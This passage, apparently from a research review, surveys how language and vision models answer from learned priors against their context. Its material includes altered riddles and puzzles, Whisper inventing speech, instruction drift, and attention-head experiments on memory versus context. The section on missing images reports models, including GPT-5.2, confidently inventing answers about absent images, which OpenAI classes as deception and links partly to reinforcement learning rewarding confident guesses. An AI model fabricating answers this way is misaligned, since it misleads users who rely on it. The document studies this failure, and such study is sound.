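Each test consists of two statements, one true and one false, and the model must judge both correctly. A case counts towards the final score only if the model has passed the three earlier tests. A model that guessed at random would pass each test a quarter of the time.

LLaVA-1.5 13B, an open model, passed the perception test in 92.1 percent of cases but passed the final test in only 42.0 percent of the cases that reached it, so poor object recognition can't explain most of its failures. GPT-4o, the best model tested, passed the final test 89.8 percent of the time.

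Testing in stages also reveals differences between models with similar overall scores. Across all cases, LLaVA-1.5 13B passed the language-prior test 20.9 percent of the time and InstructBLIP 7B passed 21.0 percent. Among the cases where each model had passed the earlier tests, LLaVA passed 42.0 percent and InstructBLIP 14.6 percent. In many of the cases LLaVA failed, it lacked the necessary knowledge or rejected the absurd sentence, whereas InstructBLIP often failed even when it had the knowledge and accepted the sentence.

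The third test also measures prior override, since the model has an explicit sentence to follow and may still answer from common sense. It shows whether the model overrides the claim in any form or only when the evidence is visual. The perception test is weaker because, in the example, it shows that the model recognised the statue but not whether it recognised the sword, which is the detail that matters.

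To look for that detail inside the network, Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of vision encoders, and it identified the number of legs with 95 percent accuracy. At least in systems with such encoders, the language model therefore receives enough information to count the legs. Outsiders can't access the encoders of the five commercial models.

Alzahrani and colleagues measured how much attention models paid to the parts being counted as they answered. These parts received more attention when the answer was right than when it was wrong, by 35 percent in Qwen3-VL-8B and 20 percent in Gemma-3-4B. To test whether the extra attention helped cause the right answers, the researchers doubled or tripled the weight of those parts in selected attention heads, then rescaled the weights to add up to 1. Accuracy on altered images rose by an average of 3.3 points across 14 open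 models.

That gain is an upper estimate, because the researchers tried 12 settings and kept the best one for each model. They also had to mark the right part of the picture by hand. Too little attention to the evidence seems to be one cause of the errors, but this correction removes only a small part of them.

Two further experiments suggest that recognising the subject triggers the prior. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models must have identified the parrot from the picture. Blurring everything except the counted parts raised accuracy by 4.3 points. This blur weakened the prior by making the subject harder to recognise, whereas Barua and colleagues had blurred the evidence itself.

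### Questions about missing images

When a question refers to an image that is missing, any specific answer has to come from the question and the model's prior. The model should say that the image is missing. OpenAI tested this by removing the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 model still gave confident answers 86.7 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for GPT-5.

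OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) attributes such behaviour partly to reinforcement learning, which can reward a confident guess even when the model's reasoning is uncertain. OpenAI trained GPT-5 on tasks with important content missing, including questions about unavailable images, and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete them. The 9 percent figure therefore shows that training can suppress this failure when it targets the problem directly.

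The improvement did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published four months later with GPT-5.2, reports much higher rates. It separates questions by how strictly they specify the answer's format.

| Model (reasoning version) | Strict format (%) | Lenient format (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 34.3 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8 | 54.0 |

OpenAI says that some questions included instructions such as "Only output an integer", and that GPT-5.2 prioritized following them over admitting that it had no image. This explains the gap between its two scores, but not the rise from 34 to 54 percent on questions with a lenient format. GPT-5.1 made up answers equally often with strict and lenient formats, so a strict format doesn't always lead to more made-up answers. The earlier 9 percent came from a test that OpenAI did not divide by format, so the size of the increase between GPT-5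 and GPT-5.1 is uncertain.

OpenAI classes these answers as deception. Over the same period, the deception rate it measured in real ChatGPT traffic fell from 7.7 percent for GPT-5.1 to 1.6 percent for GPT-5.2, so a model can improve in general use and still get worse at this task. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates deception from prompts that resemble ordinary traffic, so its results can't be compared directly with the missing-image scores.

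### Sentences that nobody spoke

Speech recognisers have a similar problem when a recording goes silent. Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, has an encoder that turns up to 30 seconds of sound into vectors and a decoder that writes the transcript. The decoder is in effect a language model with sound as its context. Silence or noise provides little information about what to write, so the decoder may produce a sentence that was common in its training transcripts. The first words of that sentence then make the rest of it more likely, as in a detached translation.

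Whisper, introduced in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), can mark a segment as containing no speech. Radford and colleagues found that the probability of this marker was not reliable enough alone, so the program discards a segment only if the marker is likely and the transcript's average log-probability is low. A stock phrase produced for a segment without speech can pass this check, because the prior alone may give it a high probability.

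In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) compared transcripts that Whisper produced in 2023 with what the speakers had said. The speakers were people with aphasia, a disorder that affects speech and language, and a control group. About 1 percent of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were nowhere in the recording. Of these invented passages, 38 percent were harmful, for instance because they described violence or made false claims about people. Invented passages were more common for speakers with longer stretches without speech, as one would expect if the decoder relies on its prior during silence.

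Later work has reduced the problem for recordings without speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) traced more than 75 percent of Whisper-large-v3's inventions on a set of city noises to three of the 20 attention heads in its decoder. Further training of those heads on sounds without speech cut such inventions by more than 80 percent and barely affected accuracy on ordinary speech. Pauses in real conversation, which caused trouble in the 2023 recordings, are harder than pure noise because the decoder has to transcribe the words on either side and write nothing in between.

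## Altered tasks answered as the familiar ones

A prior can favour a whole task as well as a single fact. When a question closely resembles a well-known problem, a model may solve that problem instead, even though a changed word or an added condition calls for a different answer. The context here is the question itself, and most of its words also appear in the well-known version, so the altered part has to outweigh them.

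### Proverbs and ciphers

Early evidence came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the winners. In one of them, Memo Trap, the model has to end "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" instead of "fonder". In most model families, accuracy fell steadily as models got larger, and GPT-4 did worse than chance and worse than every GPT-3 model.

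The test has a flaw, because a model could write "fonder" and still go on to end the sentence with "heavy". Another winner, Redefine, avoids this problem. It tells the model to redefine π as 462 and asks for the first digit of π. In every model family, the largest model did worse than the smallest. However, *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that with one worked example in the prompt, accuracy on all the contest's tasks either stayed level or recovered in the largest models.

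In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted failures of this kind from the way models learn. A model trained to predict the next word of internet text should do better on common tasks than on rare ones, and better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even if likelihood has no bearing on what is right.

"Embers of Autoregression" tested GPT-4 on ciphers that shift every letter along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in internet text than a shift of 12, though neither is harder to undo. GPT-4 correctly decoded one sentence from the common cipher as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." It incorrectly decoded the same sentence from the rare cipher as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." GPT-4 could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but when asked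 to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2.

GPT-4 did not give the answer to the familiar task in either case. It did the rare task badly, and with the cipher it produced fluent English that had little to do with the message, much like a detached translation. It also decoded 51 percent of messages when the hidden text was a likely sequence of words but only 13 percent when it was an unlikely one, although the cipher fully determines the answer either way.

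OpenAI's o1 was an early reasoning model, trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that o1 performed nearly as well on rare tasks as on common ones. It formed acronyms from the second letter of each word with 99.9 percent accuracy, compared with 100 percent for first letters. The gap returned on harder versions, such as sorting words that all begin with "i" into reverse alphabetical order. o1 was also still more accurate when the correct answer was more likely, with accuracy on ciphers ranging from 92 percent for the most likely messages to 47 percent for the least likely.

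### Riddles with the trick removed

A well-known riddle describes a cowboy who rides into town on Friday, stays for three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that his horse is named Friday. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the second "Friday" to "Monday", which leaves nothing to explain, since Monday comes three days after Friday. They altered 30 riddles in this way and gave both versions to nine models, ten times each. They also gave 100 people six riddles each.

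| | Real riddles (% correct) | Trick removed (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 |
| Average of all nine models | 84.9 | 50.7 |
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 |

The models had looked for a trick in 90.8 percent of their wrong answers to altered riddles. To test whether memory was responsible, the researchers gave each model the first 40 percent of each real riddle and asked it to continue word for word. For each standard deviation of closer match to the original wording, the odds of a right answer rose by 43 percent on the real riddle and fell by 24 percent on its altered version. A fall of that size would take a model from 50 percent correct to about 43 percent.

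A model that has memorised a riddle doesn't always give the familiar answer to an altered version. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43 percent of the riddles almost word for word, yet Claude's accuracy fell by 63 points on the altered versions and Gemini's by only 10.

The human scores show that the altered riddles are easy to read. They are weaker evidence of how people who know the original would do. The researchers excluded answers from people who had already heard the riddle, so most participants had no remembered answer to resist.

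All of the models also ran without extended reasoning and were prompted to give one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. This left them little room to detect that the obvious trick no longer worked.

### When the model can reason first

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, tested reasoning models on a similar set of 97 well-known puzzles, each edited slightly so that the answer became obvious. In one original puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all become the same colour, and proving this takes some thought. The edited version has 15 purple chameleons, so each can meet a yellow one, which leaves every chameleon maroon.

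OpenAI's o3 solved 87.6 percent of the original puzzles and 74.2 percent of the easy versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 93.8 to 62.9 percent, while GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length, fell from 75.3 to 19.6 percent. The reasoning models did better overall, but they still solved a smaller share of the easy versions than of the more difficult originals.

To check that the models could handle the logic, the researchers rewrote 64 of the easy puzzles in new settings. In one, the chameleons became football fans who switch to a third team whenever they meet a rival. Every model did better on the rewritten versions, so the resemblance to a famous puzzle caused some of the errors. For o3 the difference was small, with 80 percent correct on the rewritten versions and 75 percent on the easy ones. O3 did slightly better on the easy versions of these 64 puzzles than on the originals, so its overall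 decline must come mostly from the other 33.

Even a correct answer can contain traces of the famous solution. When asked about the 15 purple chameleons, o1 correctly replied that all of them could become maroon. But it reached that answer by adapting the original proof of impossibility and finding that the contradiction no longer arose. It never described the meetings that would turn them maroon.

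*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) found signs in models' reasoning that they had recognized a familiar problem. One question states that in a room of n people there is a 50.7 percent chance that two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is one, but models often began by remarking that the problem resembled the birthday paradox and then attempted a complicated solution. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 became less accurate when prompted to reason for longer.

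Adding irrelevant mathematical statements to these questions tended to raise accuracy, most clearly for o3. Adding them should make a question harder unless they also hide its resemblance to the paradox, so the result is good evidence that recognising the problem caused some of the errors.

### Understanding a condition and then dropping it

A model may also overlook the altered condition, which would be a reading failure rather than a prior override. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, tried to separate the two with ReasoningTrap, a set of 164 altered problems. Of these, 84 are maths problems based on AIME, an American school competition, and the MATH500 collection. The other 80 are puzzles. In one, a gardener needs three gallons of water and has jugs that hold two, three, four and five gallons, so filling the three-gallon jug is enough.

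The main measure counts only attempts in which the model seems to have understood the condition:

correct attempts that show understanding / all attempts that show understanding

If 80 of 100 attempts show understanding and 40 of those 80 are correct, the score is 50 percent, regardless of the other 20. The table compares reasoning models with counterparts that answer without extended reasoning.

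| Without / with extended reasoning | Altered AIME (%) | Altered puzzles (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct / QwQ-32B | 59.1 / 49.2 | 40.9 / 39.1 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning off / on | 46.2 / 24.1 | 74.2 / 38.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 54.7 / 49.1 | 66.2 / 51.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off / on | 58.6 / 50.5 | 70.1 / 69.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off / on | 57.8 / 57.0 | 80.0 / 65.9 |

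The reasoning model scored lower in every pair, but some of the gaps are weak evidence. On AIME, the error ranges for QwQ-32B and its counterpart overlap. Counting all attempts, QwQ-32B trails by less on AIME, with 42.5 percent against 45.8, and leads on the puzzles, with 38.4 percent against 30.2. The evidence for Qwen3-235B is much stronger, because reasoning lowered its accuracy even with all attempts counted, from 43 to 21 percent on AIME and from 65 to 38 percent on the puzzles.

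The measure may favour models that write briefly. GPT-4o-mini judged whether a model had understood by checking if its first 15 paragraphs resembled part of the correct solution. A short answer can fit entirely into 15 paragraphs, so the judge would also see the conclusion. If a wrong conclusion led the judge to decide that the model hadn't understood, the failure would not be counted.

Three of the six altered maths problems that the paper prints as samples also have wrong answer keys. One key lists x = −1 as a solution to an equation with x² − 1 in the denominator. Another gives a minimum for a sum that has none, because one of its terms must be greater than 1 but can be arbitrarily close to it. The third gives 1/36 as the smallest positive value of a fraction that can equal 1/84, as in (2 × 3 × 5 − 1 × 4 × 6) / (7 × 8 × 9). A model that reasoned correctly would lose marks on these problems.

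### How the familiar solution takes over

Jang and colleagues also measured how much of the familiar solution appeared in a model's reasoning. They split the reasoning into paragraphs, turned each one into a vector and compared it with the solutions to the original and altered problems. The contamination ratio is the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution than to the altered one. Accuracy hardly changed until this share reached about 40 percent, then dropped sharply.

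When reasoning models answered wrongly, contamination had grown as the reasoning went on. Models without extended reasoning showed no consistent pattern. The cause may be the same as in a detached translation, in that once a chain of reasoning contains a few steps of the famous solution, the remaining steps are its most natural continuation.

The researchers stopped Qwen3-32B after 2,000 tokens and made it answer, to test whether shorter reasoning would help. Its score rose from 33 to 54 percent on the altered AIME problems but fell from 75 to 31 percent on the originals, so shortening the reasoning is not a general fix. OpenAI's o4-mini did worst on the altered problems at its lowest reasoning setting, scoring 31 percent, compared with 42 percent at the middle setting and 37 percent at the highest.

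The researchers describe three ways in which models set a condition aside:

- **Interpretation overload:** the model tries several readings of a plain statement and may settle on one that restores the familiar problem. Told that a pair of rabbits was permanently infertile, one model decided that this meant temporarily infertile. It could then apply the Fibonacci sequence, which describes how a population of breeding rabbits grows in a famous puzzle.
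- **Input distrust:** the model assumes that the question contains a typing error, a mistranslation or some other mistake. One prompt stated that the problem was not the Tower of Hanoi, a classic puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The model took the statement for a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.
- **Partial instruction attention:** the model follows only some of the instructions, usually the later or more prominent ones.

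### Newer models and ordinary questions

Later tests of reasoning gave mixed results. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) alters the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about choosing between doors, so that the famous advice to switch is wrong. Several models still advised switching. The paper also disguises well-known paradoxes without changing their structure, and models without active step-by-step reasoning did worst on these.

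*BrainBench* (2026) has a category of trick questions that exploit default assumptions. Extended reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on these by 20 points, to 87 percent, but made no difference to GPT-5.4's. In *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash broke a strict constraint far less often with reasoning, but distorted facts slightly more.

The problem extends beyond famous puzzles. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tests models on 500 everyday situations. Each prompt gives two options and states the constraint that decides between them. Error rates were 3.6 percent for a Gemini model, 8.8 percent for a GPT model, 16.2 percent for a Claude model and 36.4 percent for DeepSeek-chat. At least one of the four failed on 42 percent of the questions, so the errors were not confined to a few badly written items.

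In medicine, *MedEinst* (2026) alters patient descriptions so that the usual diagnosis no longer fits. Gemini 2.5 Pro still gave the usual diagnosis at a rate of 60.9 percent, higher than some less capable models. The paper argues that stronger models are more susceptible because they have stronger priors, but it reports no meaningful correlation between size and robustness across the models it tested.

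### Suspecting a typing error

It may be reasonable for a model to solve the famous version of an altered puzzle. Most people who type something very close to a famous puzzle probably want the famous one, so a model that treats the difference as a mistake is doing what a good spelling corrector would do.

Jang and colleagues tested whether models fail because they suspect an error in the problem. They added hints, for example that the problem contained no typing errors and that the model should follow the instructions as given. Depending on the hint, Qwen3-32B's score rose from 33 percent to 38–45 percent on the altered AIME problems, and from 35 percent to 38–47 percent on the altered MATH500 problems. Suspicion of an error therefore seems to explain some of the failures, but most remained even with the hints.

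A typing mistake can't plausibly explain other altered prompts, such as those that include "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem" or redefine π as 462. The Inverse Scaling Prize also had a task called Resisting Correction, in which the model must copy a sentence exactly. It should reproduce a misspelling such as "prios" for "priors" even if it rightly recognises the typo. Larger models corrected the spelling more often than small ones, and GPT-4 made the same mistake in an example from McKenzie and colleagues.

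Fascendini and colleagues consider a related defence, that expecting a trick is rational because nearly every riddle in the training data has one. They reply that the models still fail to check whether the question needs a trick. This reply is convincing for the cowboy who leaves on Monday, since the story makes sense as written, but less so for another of their altered riddles, "Has keys and can open locks. What am I?" The expected answer is a locksmith or anyone else with keys, but few people would ask this unless they had misremembered the riddle about a piano.

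When a changed puzzle might be a mistake, a model can answer the question as written and also mention the famous version, which would help the user in either case. But Malek and colleagues found that models sometimes gave almost exactly the famous solution without mentioning that the puzzle was different.

### Instructions that fade

A model can also stop following an instruction as a conversation goes on, even when the task doesn't resemble a well-known problem. A chatbot told at the start to keep its answers short may do so for several turns and then return to its usual length. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, measured this drift by having two chatbots, each with its own instructions, talk to each other. LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5 drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds.

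The researchers attribute the drift partly to attention decay. Each attention head has a fixed total of attention to distribute among the instruction and all later messages. If a head spread its attention evenly, an instruction of 100 tokens would receive half of it in a text of 200 tokens and 2.5 percent in a text of 4,000. Real attention is uneven, but new messages still draw on the same total. Li and colleagues' remedy, split-softmax, gives the instruction extra weight while the model writes, and it compared favourably with two other methods.

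Some drift of this kind comes from the context rather than the prior. The conversation is part of the context, so a model that copies the tone of recent messages is following newer context over older. A return to the model's usual style is a clearer case of prior override, because the model would write that way without the instruction.

### Code for an older version of a library

Software libraries of ready-made functions keep changing after a model's training ends. The model may then write code for the version it was trained on, even when the prompt includes the current documentation. The function's name is familiar, like the wording of an altered riddle, but its behaviour has changed.

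*CodeUpdateArena* (Liu, Pandit and colleagues, 2024) pairs invented updates to 54 functions from seven Python packages with 670 programming tasks. The models could not have learned these updates in training. Putting an update's documentation in the prompt did not enable the open models tested, from the CodeLlama and DeepSeek families, to use the change in solving the tasks. Some of the failures may reflect weak programming or poor reading of the documentation, so code that calls the function in its old form is better evidence of prior override than code that merely fails to work.

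## How attention heads and feed-forward layers settle the conflict

When a model receives the prompt "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", it can copy "London" from the first sentence or recall "Warsaw" from training. Researchers have traced how each answer gains probability inside the network, mostly in small open models and with answers of a word or two.

### Two answers in one sum

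The network keeps a vector for every token in the prompt and updates these vectors layer by layer. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and then a feed-forward layer transforms each position separately. Both add their results to the existing vector:

vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + feed-forward output

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. The difference between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

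Because the final vector is a sum, researchers can split a logit into contributions from individual heads and feed-forward layers, apart from a rescaling step at the end. If one head adds 2 to London's logit and 0.5 to Warsaw's, it multiplies the odds of London over Warsaw by e^1.5, or about 4.5. Another head may raise Warsaw's logit more than London's, so the answer depends on each city's total across all heads and layers.

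The logit lens applies the same final matrix to a vector from an earlier layer to show which token the model would favour if it stopped there. Using it, Fouilhé and colleagues found that in every model family they tested, the two capitals separated clearly only in the second half of the network. The lens is less reliable in early layers, where the vectors may not yet be in a form that the final matrix can decode.

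### Following the prompt through the layers

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, traced prompts of this kind through GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1,200 attention heads. They set parts of the network's output to zero (ablation) and measured how the answer's probability changed. Ablating early feed-forward layers had a large effect, while ablating late ones had little or none. Attention mattered most in the middle and late layers, at the final position, where the model produces its answer.

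They also stopped the final position from attending to one part of the prompt at a time. Applied to the Poland prompt, their results suggest this sequence. Early feed-forward layers add related information to the vectors for "Poland" and "London". The final position then takes in the relation ("capital") from the question, followed by the country. In the middle to late layers, some heads extract "Warsaw" from the vector for "Poland" and others copy "London".

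The evidence for this last step comes from blocking each path. When the model answered from memory, blocking attention to the false capital made the remembered answer more likely, while blocking attention to the country in the same sentence made that answer less likely. The model also drew some stored information from the country's second mention, in the question.

Attention heads share the work of recall with feed-forward layers. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) identifies two heads in GPT-2 small that carry a country's name to the final position. One head's weights can also map the name to the country's capital, with the right city among the five highest-scoring tokens.

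Jin and colleagues also gave GPT-2 XL two sentences, one naming a country's true capital and the other a false one. The model gave the true capital 97.6 percent of the time, but it now copied the answer from the true sentence instead of extracting it from the country's name. So even an answer that matches the model's memory can come from the context.

### Memory heads and context heads

The Poland prompt comes from *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* by Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023). They measured how much each of the 384 attention heads in Pythia-1.4B added to the logit of one city compared with the other. They used the name "memory heads" for heads that consistently favoured the remembered capital and "context heads" for those that favoured the stated one.

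They then multiplied the output of one memory head by −0.7, so that it subtracted 70 percent of what it would normally add. Across 62,992 prompts, the share of answers that followed the context rose from 26 to 86 percent, and the share that came from memory fell from 43 to 4 percent. The change also removed the effect of frequency, so the model followed the context about as often for well-known countries as for obscure ones.

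Making the model use its memory was much harder. Amplifying the same head raised the share of remembered answers only from 43 to 50 percent. Yu and colleagues suggest that adjusting attention may not be enough, because feed-forward layers store much of the model's knowledge.

The memory head was also more specialised than its name implies, since its weights mainly promoted geographical words. When the researchers made the same change on CounterFact, a dataset covering many kinds of facts, the model gave fewer remembered answers, fewer answers from the context, and more answers that matched neither.

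### Suppressing the copied word

A remembered answer can also end up with the higher score because the network lowers the score of the context's answer. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2 small on 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The context's answer scored higher than the fact 96 percent of the time. Several late heads copied "Google". Two others supplied about 70 percent of the contributions against "Google" from all heads. These two also attended mainly to "Google", but they lowered its logit and did little to raise that of "Apple".

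The researchers then multiplied these two heads' attention to the false answer by five, which raised the share of factual answers from 4 to 50 percent. A similar change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised it from 30 to 50 percent. Removing the two GPT-2 heads lowered GPT-2's share from 4.13 to 0.65 percent.

In these heads, more attention to the context made the model less likely to follow it. This could explain why Chuang and colleagues found heads whose attention to a document was associated with output the document didn't support.

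Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the study and confirmed its main results in the same two models. The results were much weaker in the newer Llama 3.1 8B, where only one head strongly favoured the context's answer. Disabling that head, or amplifying the two heads that most favoured the factual answer, raised the share of factual answers from 15 to no more than 22 percent.

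The original choice of questions also affected the results. More than half of the GPT-2 prompts were about vehicles or computers, and many of the product names contain the answer, such as "Honda Aviator" and "Microsoft Office 2007". This helps explain why Ortu and colleagues found that early layers encoded the fact at the position of the product's name. The change to the two heads also worked less well in most other subjects.

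The wording of the prompt mattered as much as the heads did. Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", and this alone raised GPT-2's share of factual answers from 5 to 50 percent. When they also amplified the two heads, answers taken from the context fell to 4 percent, but factual answers rose only to 64 percent. The remaining 32 percent matched neither the fact nor the context, as one would expect if the heads suppress copying without helping recall.

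### Pruning groups of heads

A head's direct contribution to the logits doesn't include its influence on later layers. Activation patching can capture both effects. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies one component's output from one run into the other, and checks how the answer changes.

Jin and colleagues used a variant called path patching, which changes one head's output and holds the other heads fixed. For the Poland prompt, they would run a second input with a placeholder instead of "London", then rerun the original prompt with one head's output taken from that altered run. If London's lead over Warsaw shrank, that head had been supporting the context's answer.

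They then pruned the heads that worked against the desired source by setting those heads' outputs to zero. Across eight models, pruning raised the average use of memory on capital questions from 49.7 to 93.7 percent, and the average use of context from 50.3 to 88.8 percent. The table gives results for three of the models.

| Model | Remembered answers, before / after pruning for memory (%) | Context answers, before / after pruning for context (%) |
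|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 59.2 / 97.9 | 40.8 / 68.9 |
| GPT-J | 37.5 / 93.3 | 62.5 / 99.3 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 46.3 / 98.1 | 53.7 / 97.4 |

The heads chosen with questions about capitals also worked on questions about official languages, countries and continents, though not equally well. Pruning them raised LLaMA2-7B's use of memory from 31 to 91 percent on questions about continents, but GPT-2 XL's only from 37 to 51 percent on questions about countries. All of these relations are geographical, which may explain why the heads transferred here even though Yu and colleagues reported a failed transfer.

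Pruning improved the recall of correct answers by an average of 6.2 percent in a test on general questions with retrieved passages, which is some evidence that it helps beyond geography. The researchers did not measure how pruning affected the models' other abilities, and they acknowledge that the removed heads may have other functions.

### Information lost after reading

The experiments with capitals and products use short false statements. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) calculates two scores on longer answers that Llama2-7B-chat wrote from accurate documents. People had labelled the hallucinations in these answers.

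The first score measures how closely a new word matches the parts of the document a head attends to. It takes the 10 percent of document tokens that receive the most attention, averages their final vectors and compares the result with the new word's vector. The second score applies the logit lens before and after each feed-forward layer to measure how much the layer changes the probabilities. Sun and colleagues interpret this change as the amount of parametric knowledge the layer adds.

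In 1,006 of the 1,024 heads, the first score averaged higher for truthful answers than for hallucinated ones. The difference tended to be larger in copying heads, whose weights pass on the tokens they attend to, though the correlation was only 0.41. Late feed-forward layers changed the probabilities more in hallucinated answers than in truthful ones.

These scores are indirect. An unsupported word will usually resemble the document less, whatever caused the model to write it. Like the average that Du and colleagues use, the second score measures the size of a change but not its direction, so a feed-forward layer that made the document's answer much more likely would also get a high score.

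Interventions provide stronger evidence. Randomising the attention of 32 copying heads made truthful answers less likely, as did multiplying the output of five late feed-forward layers by ten. Each change had a larger effect than the same change to neighbouring heads or layers. A tenfold increase is extreme, though, and doesn't show how much these layers contribute to ordinary errors.

This result also differs from the finding in GPT-2 XL that removing late feed-forward layers has little effect. The tasks may explain the difference, since one required a single city and the other a passage of text. The interventions also differed, and amplifying a layer can disrupt a correct answer even if removing it would not.

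Copying heads can fail by attending to the wrong text, but this was the less common problem. GPT-4o judged that attention had found the relevant passage in 77.5 percent of the hallucinated cases checked, so the model must have lost the information later. Sun and colleagues suspect that heads that suppress copying, like the two in GPT-2 small, cause this loss, but they did not test it.

A detector built from the two scores had an AUC of 82.4 for LLaMA2-13B on the main dataset, compared with 80.9 for the best alternative. On a second dataset, the figures were 84.2 and 72.1. A second method uses the scores while the model generates text, amplifying the copying heads and weakening the late feed-forward layers when a token looks suspicious. In pairwise comparisons, GPT-4o rated the resulting answers somewhat more truthful than the originals.

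### Heads that change roles

If memory heads and context heads had fixed roles, researchers could find them once and adjust them whenever a conflict arose. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) tested whether the roles are fixed. They used questions with no false claim, with a false claim in a single sentence, and with the same claim in a coherent paragraph with supporting details.

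Researchers ablated the attention and feed-forward blocks of Gemma-2B layer by layer and measured how the likelihood of the correct, remembered answer changed. When the prompt contained no false claim, nearly every removal made that answer less likely. With a single false sentence, some removals made it more likely and others less. With a false paragraph, nearly every removal made it more likely. Only 6 of the 26 attention blocks and 1 feed-forward block made the remembered answer more likely in all three conditions when removed.

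Individual heads also changed roles. The table lists the four heads whose removal most raised the probability of the context's answer when the false claim was a single sentence.

| Head (layer, number) | Change with a false sentence | Change with a false paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| 15, 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 9, 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| 13, 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

All four heads oppose the context's answer when the claim is a single sentence, so they fit the usual definition of memory heads, although the paper labels them context heads. When the claim is a paragraph, two of them support the context's answer, so an intervention on those two that works in one test would have the opposite effect in the other.

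Removing more heads did not always work better. With a false paragraph, the remembered answer had a probability of 0.03. Removing the most effective head raised this to 0.12, and removing the best three raised it to 0.24. Removing the best ten raised it only to 0.14, although each of those removals helped on its own. This is probably because removing an early head changes the input to later heads, which may then behave differently.

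A small theoretical model shows how one head can have both roles. It has two layers with one head each. The head in the second layer can attend to the stated answer with strength C₁ or to the subject with strength C₂. It turns what it finds into an output with strength C₃ for copying and C₄ for recall. The model gives the remembered answer if

e^C₁ × C₃ < e^C₂ × C₄

Suppose C₁ is 2, C₂ and C₃ are both 1, and C₄ is 3. The left side is then 7.4 and the right side is 8.2, so the model recalls. If a slightly different prompt raises C₁ to 2.2, the left side becomes 9.0 and the same head copies. In this model, removing the first layer's head also makes the second layer's head switch from copying to recall. Someone who had classified both as context heads and removed both would lose recall as well as copying.

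Li and colleagues developed JuICE, short for "Just Run Twice", which adjusts only attention heads whose adjustment helps, or at least does no harm, in every type of conflict. It first runs the model normally and records these heads' outputs. In a second run, it adds positively or negatively scaled copies of the recorded outputs, so that changes in early layers don't distort the corrections made later.

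Averaged over six kinds of facts, this method raised the share of cases in which Gemma-2B gave its remembered answer despite a false paragraph from 0.2 to 73.4 percent. A version that ran only once reached 52.7 percent, and the pruning method from Jin and colleagues reached 42.4 percent. The researchers chose the heads using four examples about capitals, yet the method also worked for book authors and company founders. Interventions can therefore transfer to other kinds of facts when the choice of heads accounts for several types of conflict.

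JuICE can also make a model favor its context over its prior. When Gemma-2B had to end proverbs with an unfamiliar word, as in Memo Trap, JuICE raised its accuracy from 26.5 to 74.6 percent.

### What a strawberry usually looks like

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) ran similar experiments with images in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*. Using 469 pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, they asked five models either what colour the object was in the picture or what colour it usually is. They found a small group of heads that matter for one kind of answer and hardly at all for the other.

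The models answered the second question correctly 92 to 96 percent of the time with normal pictures but only 18 to 56 percent of the time with recoloured ones, because they tended to name the colour they saw. This is the reverse of prior override, since the models relied on the picture when the question required stored knowledge.

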